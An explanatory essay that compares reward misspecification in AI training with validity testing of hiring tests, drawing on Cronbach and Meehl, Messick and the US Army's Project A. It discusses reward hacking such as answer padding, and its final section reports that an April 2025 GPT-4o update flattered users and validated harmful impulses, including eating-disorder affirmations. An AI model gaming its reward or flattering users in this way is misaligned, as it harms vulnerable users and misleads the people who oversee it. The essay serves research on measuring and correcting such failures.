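# Does a trained objective measure what was intended? Specification gaps, construct validity and the science of personnel selection

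## Specification gaps and how a test is shown to measure what it claims

A specification gap is the difference between what developers want from an AI system and what its training signal or test rewards. Developers cannot train a system directly on a wish such as "be helpful", because training needs a number to increase. So they pick a trained objective, which is something measurable that usually goes along with what they want, and train the system to score well on it. Where the objective differs from what they want, a system can earn a high score for behaviour that nobody wanted.

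Psychologists who build hiring tests have faced the same difficulty for about a century. An employer wants people who will do a job well but cannot watch them do it before hiring them, so it relies on a score from a test, questionnaire or interview. Personnel psychologists have developed methods for checking whether such a score means what the employer thinks it means, and US law sometimes requires employers to produce the results. Some AI researchers now argue that the signals used in training need similar checks.

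### An assistant that learns from raters

Developers usually train an assistant, a language model that answers people's questions, to be helpful through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) divides this method into three stages. First, human raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Second, developers use those choices to train another model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would pick. Third, they adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Some developers replace the human raters with an AI judge and leave the rest unchanged.

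The reward model turns each question and answer into a single number, r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for comparisons of this kind, only the difference between two answers' numbers matters:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater picks A. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the last stage of training as maximising an answer's score minus a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts from the model it started as.

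Suppose that raters tend to choose thorough answers, and that thorough answers tend to be long. The reward model can predict the raters' choices from either thoroughness or length, but length is much easier to detect, so training pushes the assistant to pad its answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among its ordinary examples of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in the reward and leaves the intended task undone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the system is often optimising the objective exactly as its designers specified it, even though "hacking" suggests mischief. It also separates flaws in the reward from flaws in the training environment, such as a software bug that lets the system bypass the challenge, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. The parallel with hiring tests mostly concerns flaws in the reward, since a bug in the environment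 is more like an applicant finding the answer key.

Wang and colleagues write r* for what the developers want and r̃ for the signal they train on, and call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. They call a reward misspecified when r̃ does not rank answers in the same order as r*. The ranking condition is probably more useful, since a score that was exactly ten points too low on every answer would have a proxy gap throughout but still rank the answers correctly. No one can calculate the gap or check the ranking directly, because no one observes r*, which is also why developers train on r̃ instead.

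### Constructs, predictors and criteria

Psychologists call an unobservable quality of this sort a construct. Conscientiousness, anxiety and honesty are constructs that people infer from behaviour. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that the investigator assumes people have and that their test performance is taken to reflect. The assistant's helpfulness fits this definition well enough if we replace the person with a model.

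A predictor is the score on which an employer bases a decision. The criterion is the outcome that the score is supposed to predict, such as job performance, and in practice the word also covers whatever measure of that outcome the employer happens to have. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching note from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, names absenteeism, staff turnover and job performance among the commonest criteria. These measures can be faulty too. Following a paper that Brogden and Taylor published in 1950, the note lists four faults, of which two matter most here. Deficiency is the omission of something that belongs in the measure. Contamination is the presence of something that does not belong. If a supervisor knows that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test, that knowledge may raise her rating of his decisions, and the test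 will then seem to predict the ratings. (The remaining two faults are unequal units on the scale and bad weighting of the parts, which a developer who adds several rewards together can also commit.)

The assistant's faults fit fairly well under these headings. A rater with a few minutes per comparison often cannot tell whether a cited court case exists, or whether a piece of advice will still look sensible in a month. A quality that never affects the raters' choices cannot enter the reward, so the reward is deficient. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested reward models for this fault with six sets of tasks, each for a different dimension of preference, and found that the models often captured several of them poorly. Length, an authoritative tone, neat formatting and agreement with the user's existing beliefs are all contamination. Wang and colleagues name tone and formatting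 as features that reliably won approval from raters and that training then amplifies.

Removing a contaminant from a reward doesn't fix a deficiency, which requires measuring what the reward leaves out. If a developer removes the effect of length, for example, the reward still doesn't measure whether the court case exists.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 article that is still a standard reference, Samuel Messick applied the two faults to tests of every kind. He called deficiency "construct under-representation" and contamination "construct-irrelevant variance", and argued that both occur in all assessments. He also divided the irrelevant variance by its direction. Irrelevant difficulty pushes scores too low, as when a science test has heavy reading demands and some pupils read poorly. Irrelevant easiness pushes scores too high, as when some pupils already know the passage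 in a reading test by heart. Padding and flattery are forms of irrelevant easiness because they raise a score without improving the quality being measured.

Messick warned, however, that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of mathematical power, the term American mathematics teachers use for a broader ability. "Helpful" is similarly ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that it may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so one label covers three constructs. Whether a warm tone contaminates the reward depends on which construct the developers intended, and someone has to decide that before any statistic can help.

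A reward model is also both a predictor and a criterion. It predicts raters' choices, which are its own criterion, and developers then use its output as the criterion for the assistant's work. The raters' choices may measure helpfulness poorly, and the reward model may predict those choices poorly.

### Three kinds of evidence

Imagine an employer who has to defend three tests.

A typing test for typists is the simplest to defend. Applicants copy the kind of letter the office sends out, against the clock, and the employer argues that the test is a sample of the job. This is content evidence. Cronbach and Meehl describe the reasoning as deductive. The tester defines the universe of tasks that matter, then samples from it systematically. The strength of the argument depends on how well the test samples those tasks. If the typists spend half the day on the telephone, the test is still a sound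 measure of typing, but it is deficient as a test for the job because it leaves out the telephone work.

An aptitude test needs another defence, because its tasks may look nothing like the work. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something he does care about. To find out, he gives people the test, measures their performance separately and computes the correlation between the two. The study is predictive if he measures performance later, and concurrent if he measures it at about the same time, for instance by testing current staff. Both kinds of study provide criterion-related evidence, and the correlation is called the validity coefficient.

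Ticking boxes on a conscientiousness scale, beside statements such as "I finish what I start", is not a sample of conscientious work, and no single outcome amounts to conscientiousness, since people also miss deadlines because of illness or bad managers. The employer can only gather construct evidence, by collecting many results and checking whether they form the pattern that conscientiousness would produce. Scores should agree with colleagues' reports of who is dependable (convergent evidence) and be much less related to vocabulary (discriminant evidence). A scale that tracked vocabulary as closely as dependability would be measuring something other than conscientiousness.

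A validity coefficient, like any correlation, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Coefficients for useful tests are often modest, so it helps to know what 0.3 buys. Squared, it gives 0.09: the scores account for 9% of the variation in measured performance, which sounds like almost nothing. The psychologist William Revelle (2025), in *Psychology 405*, a set of course slides, gives a formula that converts a correlation into successful hires:

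VP = BR × SR + φ √(BR(1 − BR) SR(1 − SR))

BR is the share of applicants who would do well if the employer hired them all, SR is the share the employer does hire, and VP is the share who fall into both groups. φ is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts, whether a person passed the test and whether that person does well. If half the applicants would do well and the employer hires half, then with a φ of 0.3, VP is 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.325. This means 65 of every 100 people hired succeed, compared with 50 if the employer had hired at random.

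That slightly overstates the test's value. An employer's correlation of 0.3 is normally calculated from graded scores, and splitting them into pass and fail discards information. Revelle's charts show an underlying correlation of 0.4 shrinking to about 0.26 after such a split. By the same reasoning, 0.3 shrinks to about 0.19, and the employer gets 60 good hires in 100, or about 67 if he takes only the top fifth. These figures assume that scores and performance follow bell curves. If he picks two applicants at random, the one with the higher score will turn out to be the better worker about 60% of the time. This is well worth having for an organisation that hires thousands, but it is a weak basis for judging one person.

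Measures that each predict performance weakly can also predict it better together. Revelle recounts a study by Kelly and Fiske of people who entered training as clinical psychologists in the late 1940s. Measures of ability, interests and temperament each correlated about 0.2 to 0.25 with later performance, and 0.4 to 0.5 when combined. Assessors also spent a week on each group of four trainees, using interviews and role play, but a later team that saw only the paper materials from one year's candidates predicted their performance slightly better than the assessors had. The investigators wondered whether professionals' confidence in methods like the week-long assessment was "faith validity".

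Researchers already collect a form of criterion-related evidence for reward models. *DualEval* (2026) tested two of them on pairs of answers where humans had a clear favourite. The publicly available model picked the favourite in 57% of 195 coding pairs and 71% of 120 mathematics pairs, and a proprietary model did so in 74% and nearly 88%. Most of these figures look respectable next to the 60% that a coefficient of 0.3 implies, although excluding ties made the task easier. The larger concern is that agreement with raters is evidence about helpfulness only to the extent that the raters' choices are. A reward model that always agreed with them would also reproduce their preference for long answers.

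### Cronbach and Meehl's network

The same worry about criteria led to the idea of construct validity. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association (APA) tried to decide what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. It identified four types of validity: predictive, concurrent, content and construct. Cronbach and Meehl, who both sat on the committee, grouped the first two together as criterion-oriented validity, reducing the four types to three. They wrote their 1955 paper to explain construct validity, the new type, which an investigator needs when no available criterion is good enough to define the quality being tested.

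Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a psychologist who wants to know whether a patient's habit of counting the dots in a drawing indicates "compulsive rigidity", and checks it against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one patient as rigid, even though the man never counted dots and seemed easy-going. When asked why, the psychiatrist says the deciding factor was that the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl see no reason to think that straightening blotters is a better sample of rigidity than counting dots. The test and the psychiatrist's rating are both fallible measures of the same thing, and only habit makes one the standard for the other. The same is true in RLHF of the judgments of raters who compare an assistant's answers, which are also fallible measures treated as a standard.

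Cronbach and Meehl's solution was the nomological network, a set of expected relations that ties a construct to other constructs and, at some point, to things people can observe. They illustrate it with an imaginary test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but calling it a measure of proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might equally measure academic ambition. In their example, X also correlates 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and patients with an anxiety diagnosis score higher on average than three comparison groups. X has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, although a measure of academic ambition should correlate with them. These results support the anxiety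 interpretation and count against the ambition one. If the results had repeatedly contradicted the anxiety interpretation, the investigator would have had to abandon it, because Cronbach and Meehl insisted that inventing an explanation for bad results does not validate a test.

They also showed how to put rough bounds on contamination. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that plainly involves some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound for the relevant share, which therefore lies between 36% and 84%. The calculation applies fairly easily to a reward model. If its scores correlated 0.40 with the length of answers, and its makers held that length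 has nothing to do with helpfulness, at least 16% of the variance would be contamination. But it is hard to maintain that length is irrelevant, because some questions do need long answers.

Validating a test against a theoretical network convinces only people who accept that network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second psychologist that the test works will convince the first that it has failed. Cronbach and Meehl therefore required test developers to state their theory clearly enough for others to reject it.

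### One validity, and the professional rules

Messick argued that construct validity is the only kind of validity and that everything else is evidence for it. The traditional scheme treated content, criterion and construct validity as separate types, and a tester could substitute one for another. He thought this was fragmented and incomplete. A tester learns little from a correlation between a test and a criterion without some account of why the two should be related, and expert approval of a test's content does not show what people do when they answer it. In Messick's scheme, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and acted on, so nobody can certify a test as valid for all purposes.

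Messick named six aspects of the evidence so that testers would not quietly skip any:

- content: whether the tasks are relevant to the construct and represent it fairly;
- substantive: whether people really use the mental processes that the theory assumes;
- structural: whether the scoring combines the parts in the way the construct does;
- generalisability: whether the meaning of a score holds across groups, settings and tasks;
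- external: whether the score has the expected high and low correlations with other measures;
- consequential: what follows from using the score, intended or otherwise.

The consequential aspect has drawn much of the criticism, and theorists still dispute how much the word "validity" should cover. Messick himself counted a bad consequence against a test's validity only when it came from under-representation or irrelevant variance. He regarded the unwelcome results of an accurate measurement as a problem of social policy.

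The profession's rules have largely followed him. Three American bodies, the APA, the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), jointly produce the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. *History of the Standards* lists editions from 1966, 1974, 1985 and 1999 before the current one, from 2014. The 2014 edition treats validity as a single concept with several sources of evidence, and as a property of a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced who would lead work on the next edition, and AERA and NCME were still inviting their members' comments in 2026. SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* covers hiring in particular, and the APA approved its fifth edition in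 August 2018. A committee spent three years bringing that edition into line with the 2014 Standards. It also put the edition through a legal review, which suggests that employers often have to defend their tests to lawyers as well as to psychologists.

### The hiring standard for a trained objective

These arguments suggest treating a specification gap as a failure of construct validity and requiring the same kind of evidence for a trained objective as for a hiring test. The assistant's makers would first write down what they mean by "helpful", for which users and which uses. They would show that the questions given to raters are a fair sample of the questions users ask. They would check the reward against something other than a rater's first impression, perhaps an expert's verdict on accuracy or a later report on whether the advice worked. They would also test whether the reward rises with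 independent measures of accuracy and stays flat when they change only an answer's length or flattery.

Parts of this programme already exist. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that measurement validity comes logically before the question of how to combine raters' judgements, on which the field has spent far more effort. In their experiments on two datasets of human ratings, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. This shows how much the training signal depends on whose answers count, but not that the filtered verdicts are right. As they note, a rater who always reads "helpful" in an unintended sense will pass every test of consistency. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) lays out a pilot study in an order familiar to personnel psychologists: check that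 a proposed set of language features measures consistently, then that the features are related to one another as the theory predicts, then that they differ between the kinds of prompt where they should.

One reason to doubt that the hiring standard will transfer is that training changes the candidate. Taking a test doesn't normally change an applicant, while an assistant in training moves towards whatever raises its score. Cronbach and Meehl briefly discussed a human version of this problem, in which coaching improves test-taking without improving schoolwork. For AI, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites research in which a reward model's accuracy on familiar comparisons did not guarantee good behaviour in the model trained on it.

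The other doubt is that the candidate may understand the test. Cronbach and Meehl knew that scores can shift when the instructions change from "tell the truth" to "make yourself look good to an employer". Wang and colleagues argue that large models can already reason about how people evaluate them.

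## The US Army's Project A: defining good performance before testing for it

An employer can check a hiring test only against some measure of good work, and for most of the twentieth century employers used whichever measure they already had. In *Paradigm Shift*, Shields, Hanser and Campbell trace the standard kind of study to 1906, when the psychologist Hugo Münsterberg tested the coordination of streetcar operators in Boston and correlated their scores with measures of their performance. Personnel researchers mostly repeated such studies with other tests and jobs for the next 75 years. Researchers on Project A, which the US Army started in 1982, deliberately broke with that habit and put as much effort into defining and measuring a soldier's performance as into the tests that might predict it.

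### An entrance test validated on training grades

Since 1976 all the US armed services have used the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) to decide who may enlist. The Army also uses the scores to assign recruits to occupations. The ASVAB is a set of written tests on subjects such as vocabulary, arithmetic and mechanics. In 1980 the Department of Defense told Congress that it had made a mistake in the scoring formula that inflated the scores of weaker applicants. As a result, about 250,000 people who would normally have failed had enlisted over four years.

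Congress wanted to know how much this had harmed job performance, and the department could not say. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), the link between ASVAB scores and satisfactory work was "more assumed than empirically established". The services had validated the test mainly against grades in military training, which were credible, fairly reliable and already on file.

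Training grades had both faults that Brogden and Taylor described. They came largely from written tests, so they probably depended more on verbal ability than the job did (contamination), and they could leave out how well a recruit handled equipment (deficiency). The National Research Council warns that contamination does most harm when the irrelevant factor also affects the predictor. That was a danger here because a recruit who is good at written tests will do well on both the ASVAB and classroom tests, whether or not he can repair a truck.

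The council borrows the term "ultimate criterion" from the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who used it in 1949 for the complete final goal of selection. No one can observe this goal, and every usable measure only approximates it. It corresponds to r* in AI training, which is what developers want but cannot observe.

### From task lists to tests

The Army was taking on 90,000 to 130,000 recruits a year for some 275 occupations, too many to study one by one. The project's final report, *Improving the Selection, Classification, and Utilization of Army Enlisted Personnel* (Campbell and Zook, 1991), describes how the researchers chose 19. They favoured large occupations and those that would matter most in a war, and made sure the sample covered all the aptitudes the ASVAB was supposed to measure. Twenty-five judges then sorted short descriptions of 111 occupations by similarity, which helped the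 researchers see what they had missed, and they replaced two of their choices. The final 19 accounted for about 45% of all recruits. The budget covered a full set of performance measures for only nine of them, including infantryman, tank crewman, mechanic, medic and clerk.

For each of the nine occupations, the researchers did a job analysis, a systematic description of what the job involves. They started with the Army's manuals, which list the tasks soldiers in an occupation should be able to do, and added its occupational surveys, in which serving soldiers mark the tasks they actually do. They then dropped survey items that nobody reported doing, merged duplicates and asked senior sergeants and officers to remove mistakes, which left between 119 and 239 tasks per occupation.

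Next, 15 to 30 experienced sergeants and officers judged the tasks in each occupation. They grouped similar tasks, rated each task's importance, and estimated how ten typical soldiers would be spread across five levels of performance on it. The spread mattered because a task that everyone does equally well cannot separate good soldiers from poor ones. For the first four occupations, the judges rated importance while imagining a tense Europe just short of war. The researchers then worried that this scenario was influencing the answers, so for the other five occupations they randomly divided the judges among that scenario, peacetime training in the United States, and combat in Europe. A panel used all these judgements to pick 30 tasks for each occupation. It looked for important and frequent tasks of varying difficulty, including some from every group.

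Soldiers took a written test on all 30 tasks and a hands-on test on 15. In the hands-on test, they performed each task with real equipment while a trained sergeant read out fixed instructions and scored each step. The written questions asked how to do something rather than why, and focused on the errors soldiers make in practice. Fifteen soldiers had to complete all 15 hands-on tasks in four hours, with eight scorers, at a site within walking distance of the other tests. A task vital to the job could therefore be left out of the hands-on test because it was too long or too expensive to stage.

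Task lists also leave out much of what officers mean by a good soldier. To fill the gap, the researchers asked 77 officers and sergeants for "critical incidents", short accounts of particularly effective or ineffective behaviour that might occur in any occupation. They collected 1,315, kept 1,111 after editing, and sorted these into 13 categories. To check whether the categories meant the same thing to different people, they gave judges the definitions and had them sort the accounts again, a step called retranslation. They kept the 870 accounts that more than half the judges put in the same category and for which the judges roughly agreed on how good or bad the behaviour was. From these they wrote 11 rating scales, on qualities such as integrity, self-control and leadership, each describing low, average and high performance. Separate workshops produced scales for each of the nine occupations.

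The last source was the Army's records of awards, punishments, promotions, fitness tests and rifle scores. For awards and punishments, soldiers' own reports were more complete and up to date than their personnel files.

Between June and November 1985, the project tested about 9,500 soldiers. About 5,000 of them were in the nine fully studied occupations and each provided 12 hours of performance data. The rest each provided four hours. On average, about three fellow soldiers and two supervisors rated each person.

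### Five parts of performance

The researchers condensed all this into 31 scores and looked for groups of scores that rose and fell together from one soldier to the next. They settled on five parts of performance:

- core technical proficiency: how well the soldier can do the tasks at the centre of the occupation, such as loading and firing a tank's main gun;
- general soldiering proficiency: how well the soldier can do what every soldier must, such as finding a position on a map or putting on a gas mask;
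- effort and leadership: whether the soldier works hard, keeps going in bad conditions and supports others;
- personal discipline: whether the soldier follows regulations, shows self-control and integrity, and stays out of trouble;
- physical fitness and military bearing: whether the soldier stays in good condition and looks the part.

Campbell and Zook describe the first two as "can do" and the rest as "will do". A soldier who can service an engine perfectly may still not make the effort to do it.

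The researchers measured the "can do" parts with tests and the "will do" parts mostly with ratings, so the parts might differ only because the methods did. The model therefore included two extra factors, one for what all the written tests had in common and one for what all the ratings had in common. With these factors included, the same five parts fitted the data from all nine occupations. This fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had built the model partly from the same data and had to adjust some of the estimates by hand. But other results also point to more than one kind of good performance. Soldiers' overall ratings correlated only about 0.34 with their total hands-on scores, even after a correction for unreliable measurement.

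### What ability and temperament predicted

The researchers could now test what the ASVAB predicted. They compared it with several new sets of measures, including a 209-item temperament questionnaire scored for achievement, dependability, emotional stability and physical condition. The soldiers who answered the questionnaire had already enlisted, so they had less reason than applicants to fake their answers.

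The correlations below, from Campbell and Zook, are averages over the nine occupations. Each measures how well the best-weighted combination of scores predicted one part of performance, and is corrected for the absence of applicants the Army had rejected.

| Part of performance | Ability (ASVAB) | Temperament | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core technical proficiency | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| General soldiering proficiency | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
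| Effort and leadership | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Personal discipline | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Fitness and bearing | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The Army's entrance test predicted very well who could do the work, but poorly who would follow the rules. Adding the temperament scales barely improved the prediction of technical skill but more than doubled the correlation with discipline.

The researchers had predicted roughly this pattern before the analysis, which makes it construct evidence of the kind Cronbach and Meehl wanted. The correlations for individual temperament scales also made sense. Dependability correlated 0.30 with discipline and only 0.09 with general soldiering. Self-described physical condition correlated 0.30 with fitness and bearing, which is unsurprising, and about zero with discipline. The researchers had also expected that only ability measures would predict technical skill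 well, but soldiers' vocational interests correlated 0.35 with it.

A single overall criterion would have hidden most of this. Suppose the Army had simply added technical proficiency and discipline together, and that the two correlate 0.2 with each other. A test that correlates 0.63 with the first and 0.16 with the second will correlate with the total at

(0.63 + 0.16) / √(2 + 2 × 0.2) = 0.51

On the same assumptions, a temperament scale with correlations of 0.25 and 0.32 reaches 0.37. If the Army saw only these two figures, it would conclude that it had an excellent test for identifying good soldiers and a weaker one that it could perhaps do without. It could not tell that the excellent test was almost no help in avoiding disciplinary trouble.

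Part of the technical skill score came from written tests, which could have inflated its correlation with the ASVAB. When the researchers removed what the written measures had in common, the correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.47, so the format probably accounts for some of the original figure, though a strong relation remains. Removing what the ratings had in common raised ability's correlation with effort and leadership from 0.31 to 0.46. Campbell and Zook suggest that the effort and leadership score became more of a "can do" measure once the raters' general impression was removed. The correlation with discipline barely changed, from 0.16 to 0.19, so the main finding doesn't depend on the method of measurement.

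The 1985 study was concurrent, but the researchers later gave a revised set of tests to more than 49,000 new recruits to follow them through their service. *Validity Information*, a page on the official ASVAB website, gives a correlation of 0.69 between ASVAB scores and core technical proficiency among soldiers in their second tour. The scores evidently still predict technical skill well after training.

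Project A was the Army's part of a programme across all four services, but the wider programme defined performance more narrowly. It measured how well people can do their jobs and deliberately left out whether they are willing to. The National Research Council defends this choice by arguing that effort and discipline matter about equally in every job, so they don't help decide where to place a recruit, and that the ASVAB was never designed to measure them. This is reasonable if the only question is placement, but a study restricted to proficiency would have found the 0.63 correlation and missed the 0.16 correlation.

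The Army still needs a single ranking to decide which soldiers to promote. Campbell and Zook regard how much each part should count as a value judgement for the organisation to make. The researchers therefore asked about 700 officers and sergeants to weight the five parts for 20 occupations. Core technical proficiency received the highest weight in 13 occupations, while effort and leadership was weighted highest in six, mostly combat occupations. Fitness and bearing came last in all 20. Officers gave more weight to effort and less to fitness than sergeants did. Individuals agreed surprisingly little. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, the reliability of one officer's weights was about 0.29 and of one sergeant's about 0.15, so the weights became stable only when averaged over many people.

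### A job analysis for an AI assistant

An AI assistant's closest equivalent to a job description is the document in which its developer says how it should behave. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI revises the Model Spec over time. An August 2026 update, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, clarified how an assistant should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about its capabilities and limits.

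Documents like these correspond to the Army's manuals, which were only the starting point for Project A. A developer who followed the Army's steps would next need the equivalent of the occupational survey, a count of what people ask the assistant to do. Conversation logs could supply it, if the developer can use them without violating users' privacy. The count would probably reveal tasks nobody had planned for and show that some planned tasks rarely occur.

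Experts would then judge how serious a mistake would be, separately from how often the task comes up. Questions about which cleaning products are safe to mix may be a tiny share of an assistant's traffic, but a wrong answer can put someone in hospital. If a developer samples training questions in proportion to traffic, these questions will have almost no effect on the reward. The Army's problem with scenarios also applies here, because the importance of a correct drug dose depends on whether the person asking is a nurse on a ward or a novelist.

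Critical incidents would be useful for the qualities that are hardest to define. A developer could collect several hundred examples of notably good and bad behaviour, sort them under headings such as "honest", "helpful" and "respects the user's instructions", and see whether other people sort them the same way. Where they don't, the heading is too vague to train on. This cheap test would catch, before anyone paid for ratings, the problem Ghafouri and colleagues describe, in which raters read "helpful" in several ways.

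The most valuable feature of Project A to copy is probably its separation of competence from conduct. Suppose a user asks an assistant to fix a program without touching the database. Competence is whether the program now works, while conduct includes whether the assistant left the database alone and whether it admits that one of the tests still fails. A rater who picks the better of two answers combines these in one choice, much as the Army's supervisors seemed to judge technical skill and dependability together. If the reward is a single number, good code can make up for a false report about the tests. Separate scores let a developer see when this happens and require a minimum standard of conduct that skill cannot offset.

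Competence is easier to test than conduct. An examiner with a checklist can establish whether a soldier can strip a rifle, but not whether he keeps it clean when nobody is looking. For that, the Army had to rely on its records and on people who had worked with him for months. A benchmark of coding problems, like the hands-on test, measures an AI assistant's competence. Evidence about its conduct would have to come from long stretches of ordinary use, including times when the assistant had no sign that anyone was checking.

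A developer should not copy every part of this work. The services chose tasks on which soldiers' scores would vary widely, and they scored each soldier relative to the others. The National Research Council objected that this could not show whether any soldier was good enough, which Congress had wanted to know. Reward models trained on comparisons have the same weakness, because the better of two answers about cleaning products may still be dangerous.

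An assistant doesn't have a job in the sense that a tank crewman does, which complicates the comparison. People use the same system to write poems, debug software and ask about a rash, and no list of 30 tasks will represent all of that. The Army had a similar problem, with some 275 occupations and one entrance test. It defined four of the five parts of performance in the same way for everyone and let only core technical proficiency vary. The data supported this division, since the predictors of the four common parts worked in much the same way across the nine occupations, while predicting core technical proficiency required different weights in different jobs. A developer could similarly keep one set of conduct criteria for every use and write separate competence criteria for coding, medical questions and other uses.

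I think this answers much of the objection, though not all of it.

The National Research Council reports that generalising from the occupations studied to the rest proved difficult, and suggests that the services might have done better if they had analysed the abilities each job requires as well as its tasks. People find new uses for AI assistants much faster than the Army creates new occupations, so a developer would have to keep repeating the survey. The Army identified its five parts of performance from differences among thousands of soldiers, but a developer has only a few models to compare. The developer also cannot assume that a model that is careful and honest about code will be equally so about medicine.

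## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025: a contaminated training signal that passed its tests

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them. AI researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or praise users when the facts or the users' interests call for disagreement. The update had passed OpenAI's tests, but the company withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The accounts describe in unusual detail what OpenAI knew before it released the update.

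### The update and its withdrawal

The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains these updates. It fine-tunes a base model on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights affect the result. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, newer data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

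Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company gives no figures, but an example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that adding flattery to an answer lowers its main reward by 0.2 and raises its thumbs signal by 0.5. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight and the main reward has the rest, the total changes by 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.06, so training discourages flattery. Raising the thumbs signal's weight to 40% makes the change 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.08, so training encourages flattery.

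OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of training and says the fault came from focusing too much on short-term feedback. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI already used the ratings in some form and the update gave them more influence. Neither account mentions retraining the model without the extra signal to test this, so OpenAI's explanation is an informed judgement.

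The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Fortune (2025) reported that a user called Pliny had compared the system prompts. The old one instructed the model to try to match the user's "vibe", and the new one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

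OpenAI says the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and it supplied them.

The problem probably began before the April update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that OpenAI's leaders began receiving puzzling emails in March from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, the investigation identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot; nine were hospitalized and three died. These reports do not link all the cases to the version that OpenAI withdrew.

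### What OpenAI knew before release

OpenAI had four main kinds of evidence about the update:

- Offline evaluations: fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. They could show whether the model had become less capable, and the results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations: tests of whether a malicious user could get harmful help, and of answers on subjects such as suicide and health. They could show whether the model would assist an attacker, but sycophancy mostly harms users who mean no harm.
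- A/B tests: trials in which a small number of users received the new version, so that OpenAI could compare thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. They could show whether people liked the model, and people seemed to.
- Testers' impressions: the views of staff who knew the Model Spec well and had spent a lot of time talking to the model. They could pick up faults that nobody had written a test for. Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

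OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process included no test for it. The company therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against vague unease, and it released the update because the users who tried it had responded well. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a summary of the New York Times investigation, describes a firmer objection from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which the company overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI has since called the release the wrong decision and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

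### Why the A/B test could not expose the fault

The A/B test and the new reward signal both measured users' approval, so the test was not an independent check on training. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, flattery contaminates both. In the invented example, the flattering answer gains 0.5 on thumbs ratings, so it also wins the A/B test, which doesn't measure the 0.2 it loses on the main reward. A bigger test would not have helped, because adding users reduces random error but not the bias from a shared liking for flattery. The US Army ran a similar risk when it validated a written entrance test against grades that came largely from written tests.

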